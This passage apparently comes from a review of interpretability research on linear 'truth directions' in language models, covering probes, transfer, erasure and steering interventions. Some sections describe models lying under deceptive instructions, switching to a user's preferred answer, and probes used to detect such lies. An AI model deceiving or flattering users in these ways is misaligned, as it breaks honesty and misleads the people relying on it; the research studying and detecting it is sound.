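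Transfer between datasets is stronger evidence than the plots. In the two larger models, probes trained only on both kinds of number comparison classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly with each of three training methods. The two subjects share almost no wording, so a feature specific to numbers can't explain the result. But Marks and Tegmark accept that such simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

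### How training could produce a truth direction

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose a reason why a model trained to predict text would represent truth at all. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model that detects one falsehood can then assign a higher probability to others. They tested for this pattern in 71,274 mentions of events in 2,913 news articles, which annotators had marked as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1 per cent were false. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044 per cent of the time, but both were false 0.09 per cent of the time. This is only indirect support, because the annotators judged whether an event had happened, and an article can correctly report that something didn't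 happen.

To see what such a pattern would teach a network, Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy world. Each training example has four items, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". In a share ρ of the examples both capitals are right, and in the rest both are random. To predict the fourth item well, the network needs to know the capital of Japan and also whether this is an example with right answers, which it can infer from the first pair. If there are very many possible capitals, inferring this reduces the average prediction loss by

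H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. The saving is a full bit when half of the examples are right and 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are.

A transformer with a single layer can make the inference by comparing what it remembers with what it reads.

1. The subject "France" adds the remembered answer "Paris" to the activation and subtracts "France".
2. The next item does the reverse. "Paris" adds "France" and subtracts "Paris", while "Rome" would add "Italy" and subtract "Rome".
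3. Attention averages these contributions. After "France, Paris" they cancel, but after "France, Rome" four terms remain, so the activation is longer.
4. The layer then normalises each activation by dividing it by its length, which shrinks everything else in the activation more after a false pair than after a true one.
5. One of the things that shrinks is the prediction of the second capital, so the network becomes less confident in what it remembers.

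Normalisation also creates the truth direction. Before normalisation, true pairs lie in the middle and false pairs surround them, so no straight cut separates the two. But every activation also contains a fixed part that marks the token's place in the sequence. In the table, this part, the token's own contribution and each of the four leftover terms have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

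| Pair | Left over after averaging | Length | Fixed part before normalisation | Fixed part after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | Nothing | √2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| France, Rome | − France + Italy + Paris − Rome | √6 | 1 | 0.41 |

The fixed part is the same for every pair until the network divides each vector by its length. After that, any threshold between 0.41 and 0.71 separates true from false.

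Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the parameters of a small transformer on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99 per cent of the training examples were correct. Within 1,000 batches the model had memorised the facts and predicted the right answer even after a false first pair. The linear separation appeared abruptly at about 7,500 batches, roughly when the model's predictions began to be less confident after false pairs. When every training example was correct, the separation never appeared. Small transformers went through the same two phases when trained on ordinary sentences about one relation at a time, such as where people work.

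This is a good demonstration that prediction alone can produce an internal variable for truth, with no clue in the wording. In the toy world, "true" means that a pair matches what usually appeared in the training data, which suggests that such a variable would count a popular misconception as true. The network also uses the variable to predict how the text will continue, which sometimes means predicting a falsehood. Llama-3-8B behaves similarly. In statements about the language someone speaks, the correct word was about 4.5 times less probable after false sentences than after true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues think real models are unlikely to use exactly the same mechanism. They also leave open whether the variable would carry over from one relation to another, as a general variable for truth would have to.

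### Likely wording and unfamiliar wording

True sentences are usually more probable as text than false ones, so a truth direction might just reflect how likely a sentence is. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gives it was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about the meanings of Spanish words. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, because the most probable ending often makes a negated statement false, as "France" does after "The city of Paris is not in". A direction that works on both affirmative and negated statements therefore can't be tracking probability alone.

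They also trained probes on 10,000 texts that stated no facts and ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability almost coincide, but worse than chance on some sets where the two conflict. Probability alone therefore doesn't explain the truth directions, at least in the LLaMA-2 models.

Unfamiliar wording causes a different problem. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, putting them in the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French or Spanish. They tested ten models from four families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each version they calculated the perplexity, which is the exponential of the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model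 gave each token. High perplexity means the text is unlike what the model learned to predict. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a fall in performance can't be explained just by the truth direction moving away from where an old probe would look for it.

On simple statements in their original form, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell steadily as perplexity rose, for both linear and nonlinear probes. It fell about four times as steeply on exam questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and still fell when Haller and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. The probes were more robust on statements about marketing and sociology than on those about history, and the amount of training text on each subject didn't explain the difference.

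Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to surface form. Alternatively, a model may be unable to judge a badly garbled sentence because it no longer recognises the fact. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B directly whether the altered simple statements were true, its answers got worse faster than the probes did (a slope of −0.64, against −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the nonlinear one). If the direction tracks belief, it should stop separating statements that the model can no longer judge. The probes' decline is therefore strong evidence against knowledge that is independent of wording, but much weaker evidence against the view that the direction represents the model's assessment of each particular sentence.

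### Invented names and fictional places

A direction might also separate statements about things that appeared in the model's training data from statements about things that didn't. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this with two kinds of statement that are neither true nor false of the real world. Synthetic statements use made-up names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Fictional statements use names that probably appeared in the training data, as in "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean".

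For sixteen models, Dies and colleagues trained a probe to separate true statements from all the others. They then retrained it on the same activations with one of the other groups relabelled as true, and counted the test statements whose classification changed. As a control, they also relabelled random activations with the same mean and variance as the real ones.

| Subject | Synthetic statements relabelled | Fictional statements relabelled | Random activations relabelled |
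|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 4.8% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Uses of medicines | 12.2% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Definitions of words | 40.6% | 8.2% | 7.3% |

Relabelling fiction had at most slightly more effect than relabelling noise, and often had less. Relabelling synthetic statements had a large effect, especially for definitions, where about a third of all test statements were true ones that the new probe no longer classified as true.

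The distances between the groups help explain this. For cities, on the measure that Dies and colleagues used, the activations of false statements were 0.40 from those of true ones, while synthetic statements were 0.58 away and fictional ones 2.28. A probe must rotate a long way to put synthetic statements on the true side while keeping the nearby false ones on the other. The flips therefore show that the boundary runs close to unfamiliar statements, not that the original probe had classified them as true. The fictional statements formed their own cluster, so the models were not sorting sentences by whether the names were familiar, which would have grouped Bikini Bottom with Paris. That cluster was so far away that, in a set that mixed fact and fiction, the dominant direction could easily separate fact from fiction instead of true from false.

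### Kinds of truth and kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares statements that are true for different reasons, mostly using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its data include about 1,200 statements each on definitions, empirical facts, logic and fictional worlds, and 4,000 on ethical behaviour. Probes trained on each kind had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of that kind and also worked well on the other four. The fictional statements include "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which counts as true, so the direction can't depend only on correspondence with the real world.

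Two other sets separate the truth of a statement from the honesty of the speaker. For the first, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked them again after a user who claimed to be an expert stated a preferred answer. They counted a case as a sycophantic lie if the model switched to the user's answer. In the second, the prompt said "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and true statements count as lies.

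The probes that had transferred well reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these two sets. On the second set, where the labels are reversed, a direction for literal truth should score close to 0 and a direction for doing what the user expects should score close to 1, so the result fits neither. A probe trained on the second set scored 0.28 on the ordinary statements, meaning it tended to rank false statements above true ones. This suggests that literal truth still had some influence on it.

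The sycophantic set is harder to interpret. Switching to an expert's answer may be a lie, but it may also be a change of mind, since an expert's opinion is evidence. If the model accepted the new answer, a good probe for belief should not register a lie.

Training a text predictor to be an assistant also seems to affect how well probes detect sycophantic answers. Probes for definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on these answers in both the original 70B and 8B Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the assistant versions. Later training can therefore change how closely one kind of falsehood resembles another in the activations, even when the facts are the same.

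### Difficulty, instructions and context

A statement can also be hard to judge because judging it takes several steps. Poulis and colleagues wrote nine sets of statements, ordered by difficulty, and tested them on two Llama models and two Gemma models. The easiest sets require one or two facts about cities. Harder sets require counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", and the arithmetic sets go from one operation to three, as in (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13.

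In Llama-3.1-8B, probes for the simple facts were nearly perfect from the early or middle layers. Probes for arithmetic, and for counting over five or six cities, became accurate only in much later layers. Counting over two cities behaved like the simple facts, probably because the model can check each city separately without keeping a count. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes trained on easy statements transferred less well as the number of steps grew. They conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly where the model only has to recall facts.

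The late appearance of the direction is not evidence against belief, because a model can't judge an equation before working it out. Transfer may be poor because the model represents the result of a calculation differently from a remembered fact, or because it got the calculation wrong. Comparing the probes' outputs with the model's answers to the same equations would help distinguish these explanations.

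Poulis and colleagues also found that instructing the model to assess whether a statement is correct changed the truth directions considerably and could improve their transfer between sets of simple facts. One explanation is that the instruction makes truth relevant to the task, so the model represents it more consistently. But the instruction also leads the model to prepare a verdict, which may be what the probe detects.

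Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied what happens when a passage of relevant text comes before the statement. They gave four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters prompts to write in support of a statement or against it, with and without the passage. For each statement they subtracted the activation that led to the false completion from the one that led to the true completion. They call the result a truth vector, and compared the vectors with and without context:

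cos θ = (v_c · v_n) / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_n‖)

The angle θ was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and fell sharply towards the middle layers, though never to zero. In the later layers it stayed level or rose again. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. Context also usually lengthened the vector, which means the two activations moved further apart.

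However, these measurements don't depend on which completion is true. Swapping the labels for a statement would reverse the signs of both v_c and v_n, but the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths would stay the same. Adarsh and colleagues measured how context alters the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. That difference may include a judgement about truth, but it would exist even in a model that didn't represent whether the statement was true.

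### The answer that the model is about to give

When a prompt asks for "True" or "False", the activation just before the reply has to contain information about which word comes next. An honest, well-informed model usually gives the correct reply, so a direction that encodes the next word looks like a truth direction. Instructing the model to lie can distinguish the two, because a model that complies gives the incorrect reply.

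In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. Llama-3.1-8B judged 97 per cent of the simple affirmative statements correctly when told to be truthful and 10 per cent when told to deceive. Mistral-7B did not comply with the deceptive instruction and still got 92 per cent right.

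Long and colleagues then trained separate probes for each of the three instructions in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes could predict the reply under every instruction, and were most accurate around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The first two principal components in Llama also separated true from false city statements under every instruction. They didn't separate true from false in two sets of varied claims from other sources, presumably because differences in wording and subject accounted for most of the variance.

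They infer that the model keeps its factual judgement and reverses the answer in later layers. The probes alone can't establish this. When a model is right only 10 per cent of the time, its replies are almost the exact reverse of the truth, so any direction that predicts one also predicts the other with its sign flipped. A better test is to train a probe under the truthful instruction and apply it unchanged under the deceptive one. Its readings should stay the same if it tracks truth and reverse if it tracks the reply.

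Changing which word means "correct" is another way to separate a model's judgement from the word it is about to produce. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) takes a direction for correctness from prompts in which "Yes" means correct, then tests it on prompts in which "No" or "False" means correct. The direction became less accurate, and its accuracy fell further where the model more often followed the new meanings, with rank correlations of 0.60 for "No" and 0.54 for "False". So the direction partly tracked the word that the model was about to produce. Its accuracy did not drop this way when letters or digits stood for the answers, which suggests that the direction also contained something closer to the judgement itself.

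Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report large gains from using a direction to choose a model's answers. They averaged the difference between the activations for correct and incorrect answers to fifty questions, then chose the answer to each new question whose activations lay furthest along that direction. Gemma-2-2B got 66.5 per cent of a set of science questions right with this method, against 44.4 per cent when they chose the answer whose text had the highest probability under the model. If the direction mostly repeated the model's answer, it should have added little to what we can learn from the output.

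They also tried a direction from no answer to the correct answer. It was far more consistent across questions, yet it got only 27.6 per cent right, because it mainly tracked whether the text contained an answer, right or wrong. A large and consistent difference in activations can therefore be almost unrelated to correctness.

However, the probability of an answer's text is a weak baseline, because it also depends on the answer's length and wording. Two other studies used stronger baselines and found much smaller gains. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a detector that already combined several kinds of information from the output. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task that tested whether identifiers exist in a knowledge base, it rose by only 0.002 and 0.004, though the detector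 was already close to the maximum there. All four gains were statistically significant.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a baseline that predicted whether the model would answer correctly from features of the question, including a category that largely reflects the question's difficulty. Activations improved the prediction by 2.4 percentage points overall, which was within the variation between test runs, and worsened it by 2.5 points on obscure questions. A probe that predicts correctness may therefore have learned which questions are easy.

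Small gains like these are consistent with the belief reading. If a model's answers match its beliefs, even a perfect readout of belief would add nothing to them. It could add something only when the model gives an answer it doesn't believe. But the small gains do undermine the use of high accuracy as evidence of hidden knowledge, because a direction that merely predicted the model's answer would be just as accurate.

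### Two readings of patchy transfer

A truth direction found on one set of statements works on some other sets and fails on others. Models may have no general variable for truth, only separate ones for separate subjects. Alternatively, they might have a general direction as well as specific ones, and a probe trained on a single subject picks up a mixture of the two.

A mixture of shared and subject-specific directions can explain quite poor transfer between subjects. Suppose truth contributes 1 along a direction shared by all subjects and 2 along a direction specific to each subject. All these directions are at right angles, and each has random noise of standard deviation 1. A difference of means from one subject then points mostly along that subject's own direction. It classifies new statements about the same subject almost perfectly, but on a different subject only the shared part helps.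 Averaging over several subjects shrinks the specific parts and leaves the shared part at full size.

| Subjects in the training set | AUROC on a new subject, with a shared direction | AUROC on a new subject, without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The readings therefore differ most clearly on subjects the probe has never seen. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that a probe trained on examples of every kind did well on all of them, including the sycophantic and reversed sets, but a sum of separate directions could do the same, as in the earlier example of cities and plants. More useful evidence comes from a 2024 study it cites, in which Liu and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25 per cent of their accuracy elsewhere, while training on more than 40 varied datasets gave robust transfer to other tasks.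 That pattern favours a shared direction, although the new tasks may have had some rival feature in common with the old ones.

Researchers have also used the angles between directions as evidence for separate variables. Armstrong and colleagues found that their directions for science questions, school subjects and common misconceptions were nearly perpendicular in two small models, with cosine similarities between −0.15 and 0.15. They concluded that models represent different kinds of correctness in independent parts of the activation space.

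Ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide here, because it counts every dimension equally, including the thousands in which activations barely vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* replaces it with a version that weights each dimension by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

The directions a = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (0.6, −0.8) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.28. But if the activations have variance 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the two, the cosine similarity weighted by their covariance is 0.97. It is so high because the directions differ only in the second coordinate, where the activations vary little.

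Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure explained 98 per cent of the variation (R²) in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary measure. Part of this success follows from the definition, because the weighted measure is the correlation between two probes' readings on the test statements. If one probe classifies those statements almost perfectly, another with closely matching readings must also do well. The measure does show that nearly perpendicular directions can give the same readings, but it doesn't explain why two sets of statements share a direction. Armstrong and colleagues also found that their direction for science questions failed to transfer to common misconceptions, which is evidence that doesn't depend on angles.

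Concept erasure is a more direct approach. It removes from the activations whatever a linear probe could use to read a property. The simplest method trains a probe, scales its direction w to length one, and replaces each activation h with h − (w·h)w, so that every statement has the same position along w. It then trains a new probe on what remains and repeats these steps.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* applied this method to all kinds of statement together, and the first five perpendicular directions it found each worked on every kind. The first had an accuracy of 0.85 on logic and 1.00 on a test in which models lie about insider trading. The researchers then removed these five directions, along with several that only some kinds of statement shared, and trained probes on one kind at a time. These probes were still accurate on their own kind but close to guessing on the others.

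A second experiment used LEACE, a method that changes the activations as little as possible, to erase only the directions that carry truth for one kind of statement. Probes trained on the other kinds still classified their own kind of statement perfectly. They still transferred to some kinds and failed on others, depending on which kind had been erased. Each pair of kinds therefore seems to share some directions that a third kind lacks.

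Erasure thus rules out the two simplest explanations, a single truth direction and a set of directions with nothing in common. It doesn't show that the general directions correspond to a general variable. Suppose truth about cities varies along two directions and truth about plants along two others. Adding each city direction to a plant direction can give two perpendicular directions that separate true from false statements about both subjects, even though the model computes nothing that the subjects share. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* raises the possibility that its general directions are sums of specific ones.

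## Whether the model uses the direction

Probes and erasure show what information a model's activations contain, but not how the model uses it. Psychologists have a similar problem with g, because they can't set a person's general intelligence to a chosen value and repeat the tests. Language model researchers can move a statement's activation to any position along a direction and then run the remaining layers. These interventions test the fourth premise of the argument from a dominant direction to a belief, which is that the model uses the variable to compute its outputs.

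### Adding, removing and swapping

Let v be a direction of length one and h the activation for a statement. Researchers mainly use three interventions.

- Adding replaces h with h + αv, where the researcher chooses α.
- Removing replaces h with h − (v·h)v, as in concept erasure, so that every statement has position zero.
- Swapping gives statement B the position of statement A, by replacing h_B with h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

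Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), a true statement A has the activation (2, 1), and a false statement B has the activation (1, −2). Their positions along v are 2 and −1.

| Intervention on B | New activation | New position on v |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −2) | −1 |
| Adding 5v | (4, 2) | 4 |
| Removing v | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |
| Swapping in A's position | (2.8, 0.4) | 2 |

Adding the direction tests whether the later layers respond to it. In the table, adding moves B well past A, and a large push may reach values that the model never produces by itself. Removing the direction tests whether the model needs it for a task, but zero isn't always a neutral value. For example, setting massive activations to zero ruined a model's predictions, while setting them to their averages did no harm. Swapping keeps the position within the range of real statements. If v alone carries the model's judgement of truth,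 the model should treat B as true after the swap.

### Making a model call false statements true

Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect whether LLaMA-2-13B labels a statement true or false. They gave the model a prompt that contained two labelled examples and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one whole activation at a time with its counterpart from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far the model's answer shifted from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Three groups of activations had a large effect: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model had already encoded its answer. They chose the group at the end of the statement for their main experiment.

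In that group they added a truth direction to false statements about the meanings of Spanish words and subtracted it from true ones. The directions came from other sets of statements. They scaled each one so that, according to its own probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over a group of statements. The effect of the addition is

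(D for false statements after the push − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. If D is 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, an effect of 0.85 means D for the false ones rose to 0.42. The effect of subtraction was calculated in the same way.

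| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic probe | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
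| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic probe | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities could therefore almost reverse the model's judgements about Spanish words. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats this two-way result as more specific evidence of causal use than classification accuracy. The table also shows that a probe's accuracy reveals little about whether the model uses its direction. Truth probes produced by different methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their effects on the 13B model's judgements ranged from almost none to almost complete reversal.

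The last row is hard to explain on the belief reading. Its direction comes from the probability test described earlier, whose texts state no facts, yet adding it still closed about 70 per cent of the gap. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish statements, but they leave the question open. The size of the added vector may also have contributed, since it depended on the distance between likely and unlikely text.

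Adarsh and colleagues found similar effects with the difference of means. In every model except Qwen, they could switch the label of almost every statement, with or without a passage of context. These results come from whichever layer and strength switched the most labels.

### From a premise to a conclusion

A belief should affect other beliefs, not just the answer to a direct question about it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tests this with school science questions. One question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. In the prompt, the question is followed by some premises marked as correct, such as "December is during the winter for New York", and then by a hypothesis about which answer is right.

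In one experiment, researchers shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for the premises towards the false end of a truth direction in layers 8 to 14, then measured the hypothesis's position on the same direction. Hypotheses that the premises supported became less probable, by at most about ten percentage points, and hypotheses that the premises contradicted became more probable. We would expect this if the model draws conclusions from what it takes to be true. If the shift had made everything after the premises look false, both kinds of hypothesis would have become less probable.

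Marks and Tegmark's scaling moves activations a shorter distance when a probe's direction isn't aligned with the difference of means, which could explain some of the weak effects of logistic probes. Schouten and colleagues moved activations the same distance along every direction, and the logistic direction still had a smaller effect than the difference of means.

But irrelevant text also shifted the position of a hypothesis. For many probes trained without premises, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters moved it about as far as a relevant premise did. Training the probes with premises reduced this effect but did not remove it.

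The direction may also track whether a statement is labeled correct in the prompt, rather than whether the model treats it as true. Schouten and colleagues moved activations only at the word "correct" or "incorrect" and the full stop after it, so the intervention may have had the same effect as changing the prompt's wording. In a separate comparison of two versions of the model OLMo, the later layers of the instruction-tuned version were more sensitive to whether a premise was labeled correct or incorrect in the prompt.

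### Directions trained to flip the answer

If one direction controls a model's answers, others may do so too. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for up to five perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … such that every combination

λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + …, with no λ below zero

controls whether a model answers "Yes" or "No" to a factual statement. Geometrically, these combinations form a cone. Training rewarded directions that changed "No" to "Yes" when added to false statements, changed "Yes" to "No" when removed from true ones, and left the model's responses to unrelated instructions alone. The table shows how often removing a random combination from the cone made a correct answer wrong.

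| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference of means captures only one part of a larger truth subspace. In Gemma-2-9B, only the first axis of each cone overlapped with the difference of means (cosine similarity 0.12 to 0.23). The other axes had cosines of about a billionth, whereas two random directions in a few thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The procedure used to train the cones must therefore have made these axes perpendicular to the difference of means, so their angles aren't evidence of how the model represents truth.

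The high rates show that several directions can control the answer, but not that these directions carry truth, because the training selected them for flipping "Yes" and "No". With the directions removed, the models reliably gave the wrong answer. A model that had lost its information about truth should have to guess, so zero on these directions seems to mean "No" rather than "unknown". Without the restriction to "Yes" and "No", the models sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein", so the directions control something more general than two English words. That could still be agreement and disagreement rather than truth. Yu and colleagues found no meaningful labels for the separate axes.

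### Steering away from unsupported claims

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, studied a narrower property, whether the preceding text supports a sentence. In one of their test stories, a character described as bald later goes for a haircut. A linear probe identified unsupported sentences almost perfectly in news summaries, but less well in stories with purely logical contradictions.

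They then added the probe's direction at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B as it began to summarise news articles, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each summary contained unsupported claims. The strongest push towards "unsupported" produced such claims in 86 per cent of summaries, compared with 35 per cent for the strongest push away from it. But the push away also made 84 per cent of summaries repetitive, compared with less than 5 per cent for the push towards "unsupported".

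This suggests that the direction may instead track whether material is new or repeated. A summary that keeps repeating itself has little room for unsupported details. When O'Neill and colleagues ran a version of the probe on a million passages of unrelated text, the passages that scored furthest from "unsupported" were consistently full of repetition. The direction clearly affects what the model writes, but the fall in unsupported claims may be a side effect of increased repetition.

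### The subspace illusion

Even a swap can succeed along a direction that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output y. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit is idle, because it varies with the input but the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal from input to output. Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and we swap in positions from a run with input 5, where the hidden values are (5, 0, 5).

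| Direction of the swap | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Idle unit (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Dormant unit (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Working unit (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Idle and dormant combined (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The two runs have positions 1/√2 and 5/√2 on the combined direction, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0). The positions differ because the idle unit's value depends on the input, and the output changes because the swap also changes the dormant unit. Someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that the combined direction carries the input just as well as the working unit does.

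The other two interventions are also misleading here. Adding 2 to the dormant unit raises the output from 1 to 5. Removing the combined direction from the run with input 5 leaves (2.5, −2.5, 5), which gives an output of 0, as removing the working unit would. A direction can therefore pass all three tests even if the network does not use it in normal operation.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They gave it sentences that introduce Mary and John, say that John handed something over, and stop just before the recipient's name. The model continues with "Mary", relying on which of the two names came first. They trained one direction inside a feed-forward network and another in the main activation after the same layer, so that swapping either would make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name.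 At 100 per cent the model has no preference, and above that it prefers the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Feed-forward network | Main activation |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its idle part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the values at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the feed-forward network, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that doesn't influence the output by itself. The network has 3,072 units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its unit values have no effect on the output. Every dimension of the main activation affects at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues recommend working there, as the truth experiments above did. This version of the illusion is therefore less likely for truth directions, although a strong push could still activate a normally inactive pathway.

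### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Real inputs make activations vary partly in dimensions that later steps ignore, and Wu and colleagues see no reason why a good representation should avoid those dimensions. They apply the test for an idle part to the working unit of the tiny network. Part of that unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), cancels out in the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this new direction keeps only 20 per cent of the effect, so the test would reject the network's only working unit.

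The misleading direction does better, keeping 40 per cent under the same calculation. If we rescale what remains of each direction to length one, both keep the full effect, so the test can't distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their example. If we rotate the hidden layer's axes, the misleading direction takes the role of the working one, which is another case of rotation indeterminacy. In real models, they rely on the boundaries between components, such as feed-forward networks and attention heads, to rule out such rotations.

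Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The swap in the feed-forward network changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, so one that shifts the odds this much still matters. Their best evidence is another test, in which they gave the feed-forward network random weights and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A network with random weights has learned nothing about names, so a successful swap along a trained direction doesn't show that the component had learned the variable, whether or not we call this an illusion.

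### Controls

A common control is to push the model's activations equally hard in a random direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) learned a direction for correct answers from 200 questions and tested it on 617 others. Going from the strongest push one way to the strongest push the other way had an effect of 9.1 percentage points for the learned direction, −0.8 for a random direction, and −0.3 for a perpendicular one. Neither control effect was statistically significant. The learned direction beat the controls by at least 4 points in each of the six models tested.

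Comparing against a random direction rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. But this test is easy to pass. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, so it barely affects anything the model uses. A harder control is a direction that represents a rival explanation, such as Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text, which had a large effect.

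Another useful check is to reverse the push, because pushing opposite ways along a truth direction should have opposite effects. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that the effects of pushing along a correctness direction depended on the size of the push rather than its sign, and that the few answers that changed came mostly from the same borderline questions.

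Researchers also need to check outputs that should stay the same. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, removing the trained directions hardly changed the probabilities of the models' responses to unrelated instructions. This suggests that the removal did little general damage, but it doesn't show whether the directions represent truth or agreement. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), pushing a model's activations along a direction that tracked factuality in simple prompts biased the model towards answering "yes" to every question, although "no" was right half the time. The same push could have the opposite effect in the middle of a long conversation. A better control includes questions such as "Is this statement false?", to which a model that takes the statement to be true should answer "no".

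Removal complements addition because it doesn't force the model into extreme values the way addition does. Removing the dormant unit from the tiny network changes nothing, which correctly shows that the network wasn't using it. But removal gave the wrong result for the combined direction, so testing the direction without its idle part and swapping the whole component are also useful.

### When an intervention has no effect

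A model may use a direction even if intervening on it doesn't change the model's answers. Suppose a model stores its classification of a statement twice, as t₁ and t₂, each worth 1 for true and −1 for false, and answers "True" if t₁ + t₂ is above zero. If we remove t₁, the sum keeps the same sign and every answer stays the same, although the model normally uses both copies. We would have to remove both to see that the model depends on the information. Real models may well have such copies. After Bürger and colleagues removed the two truth directions they had identified, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities.

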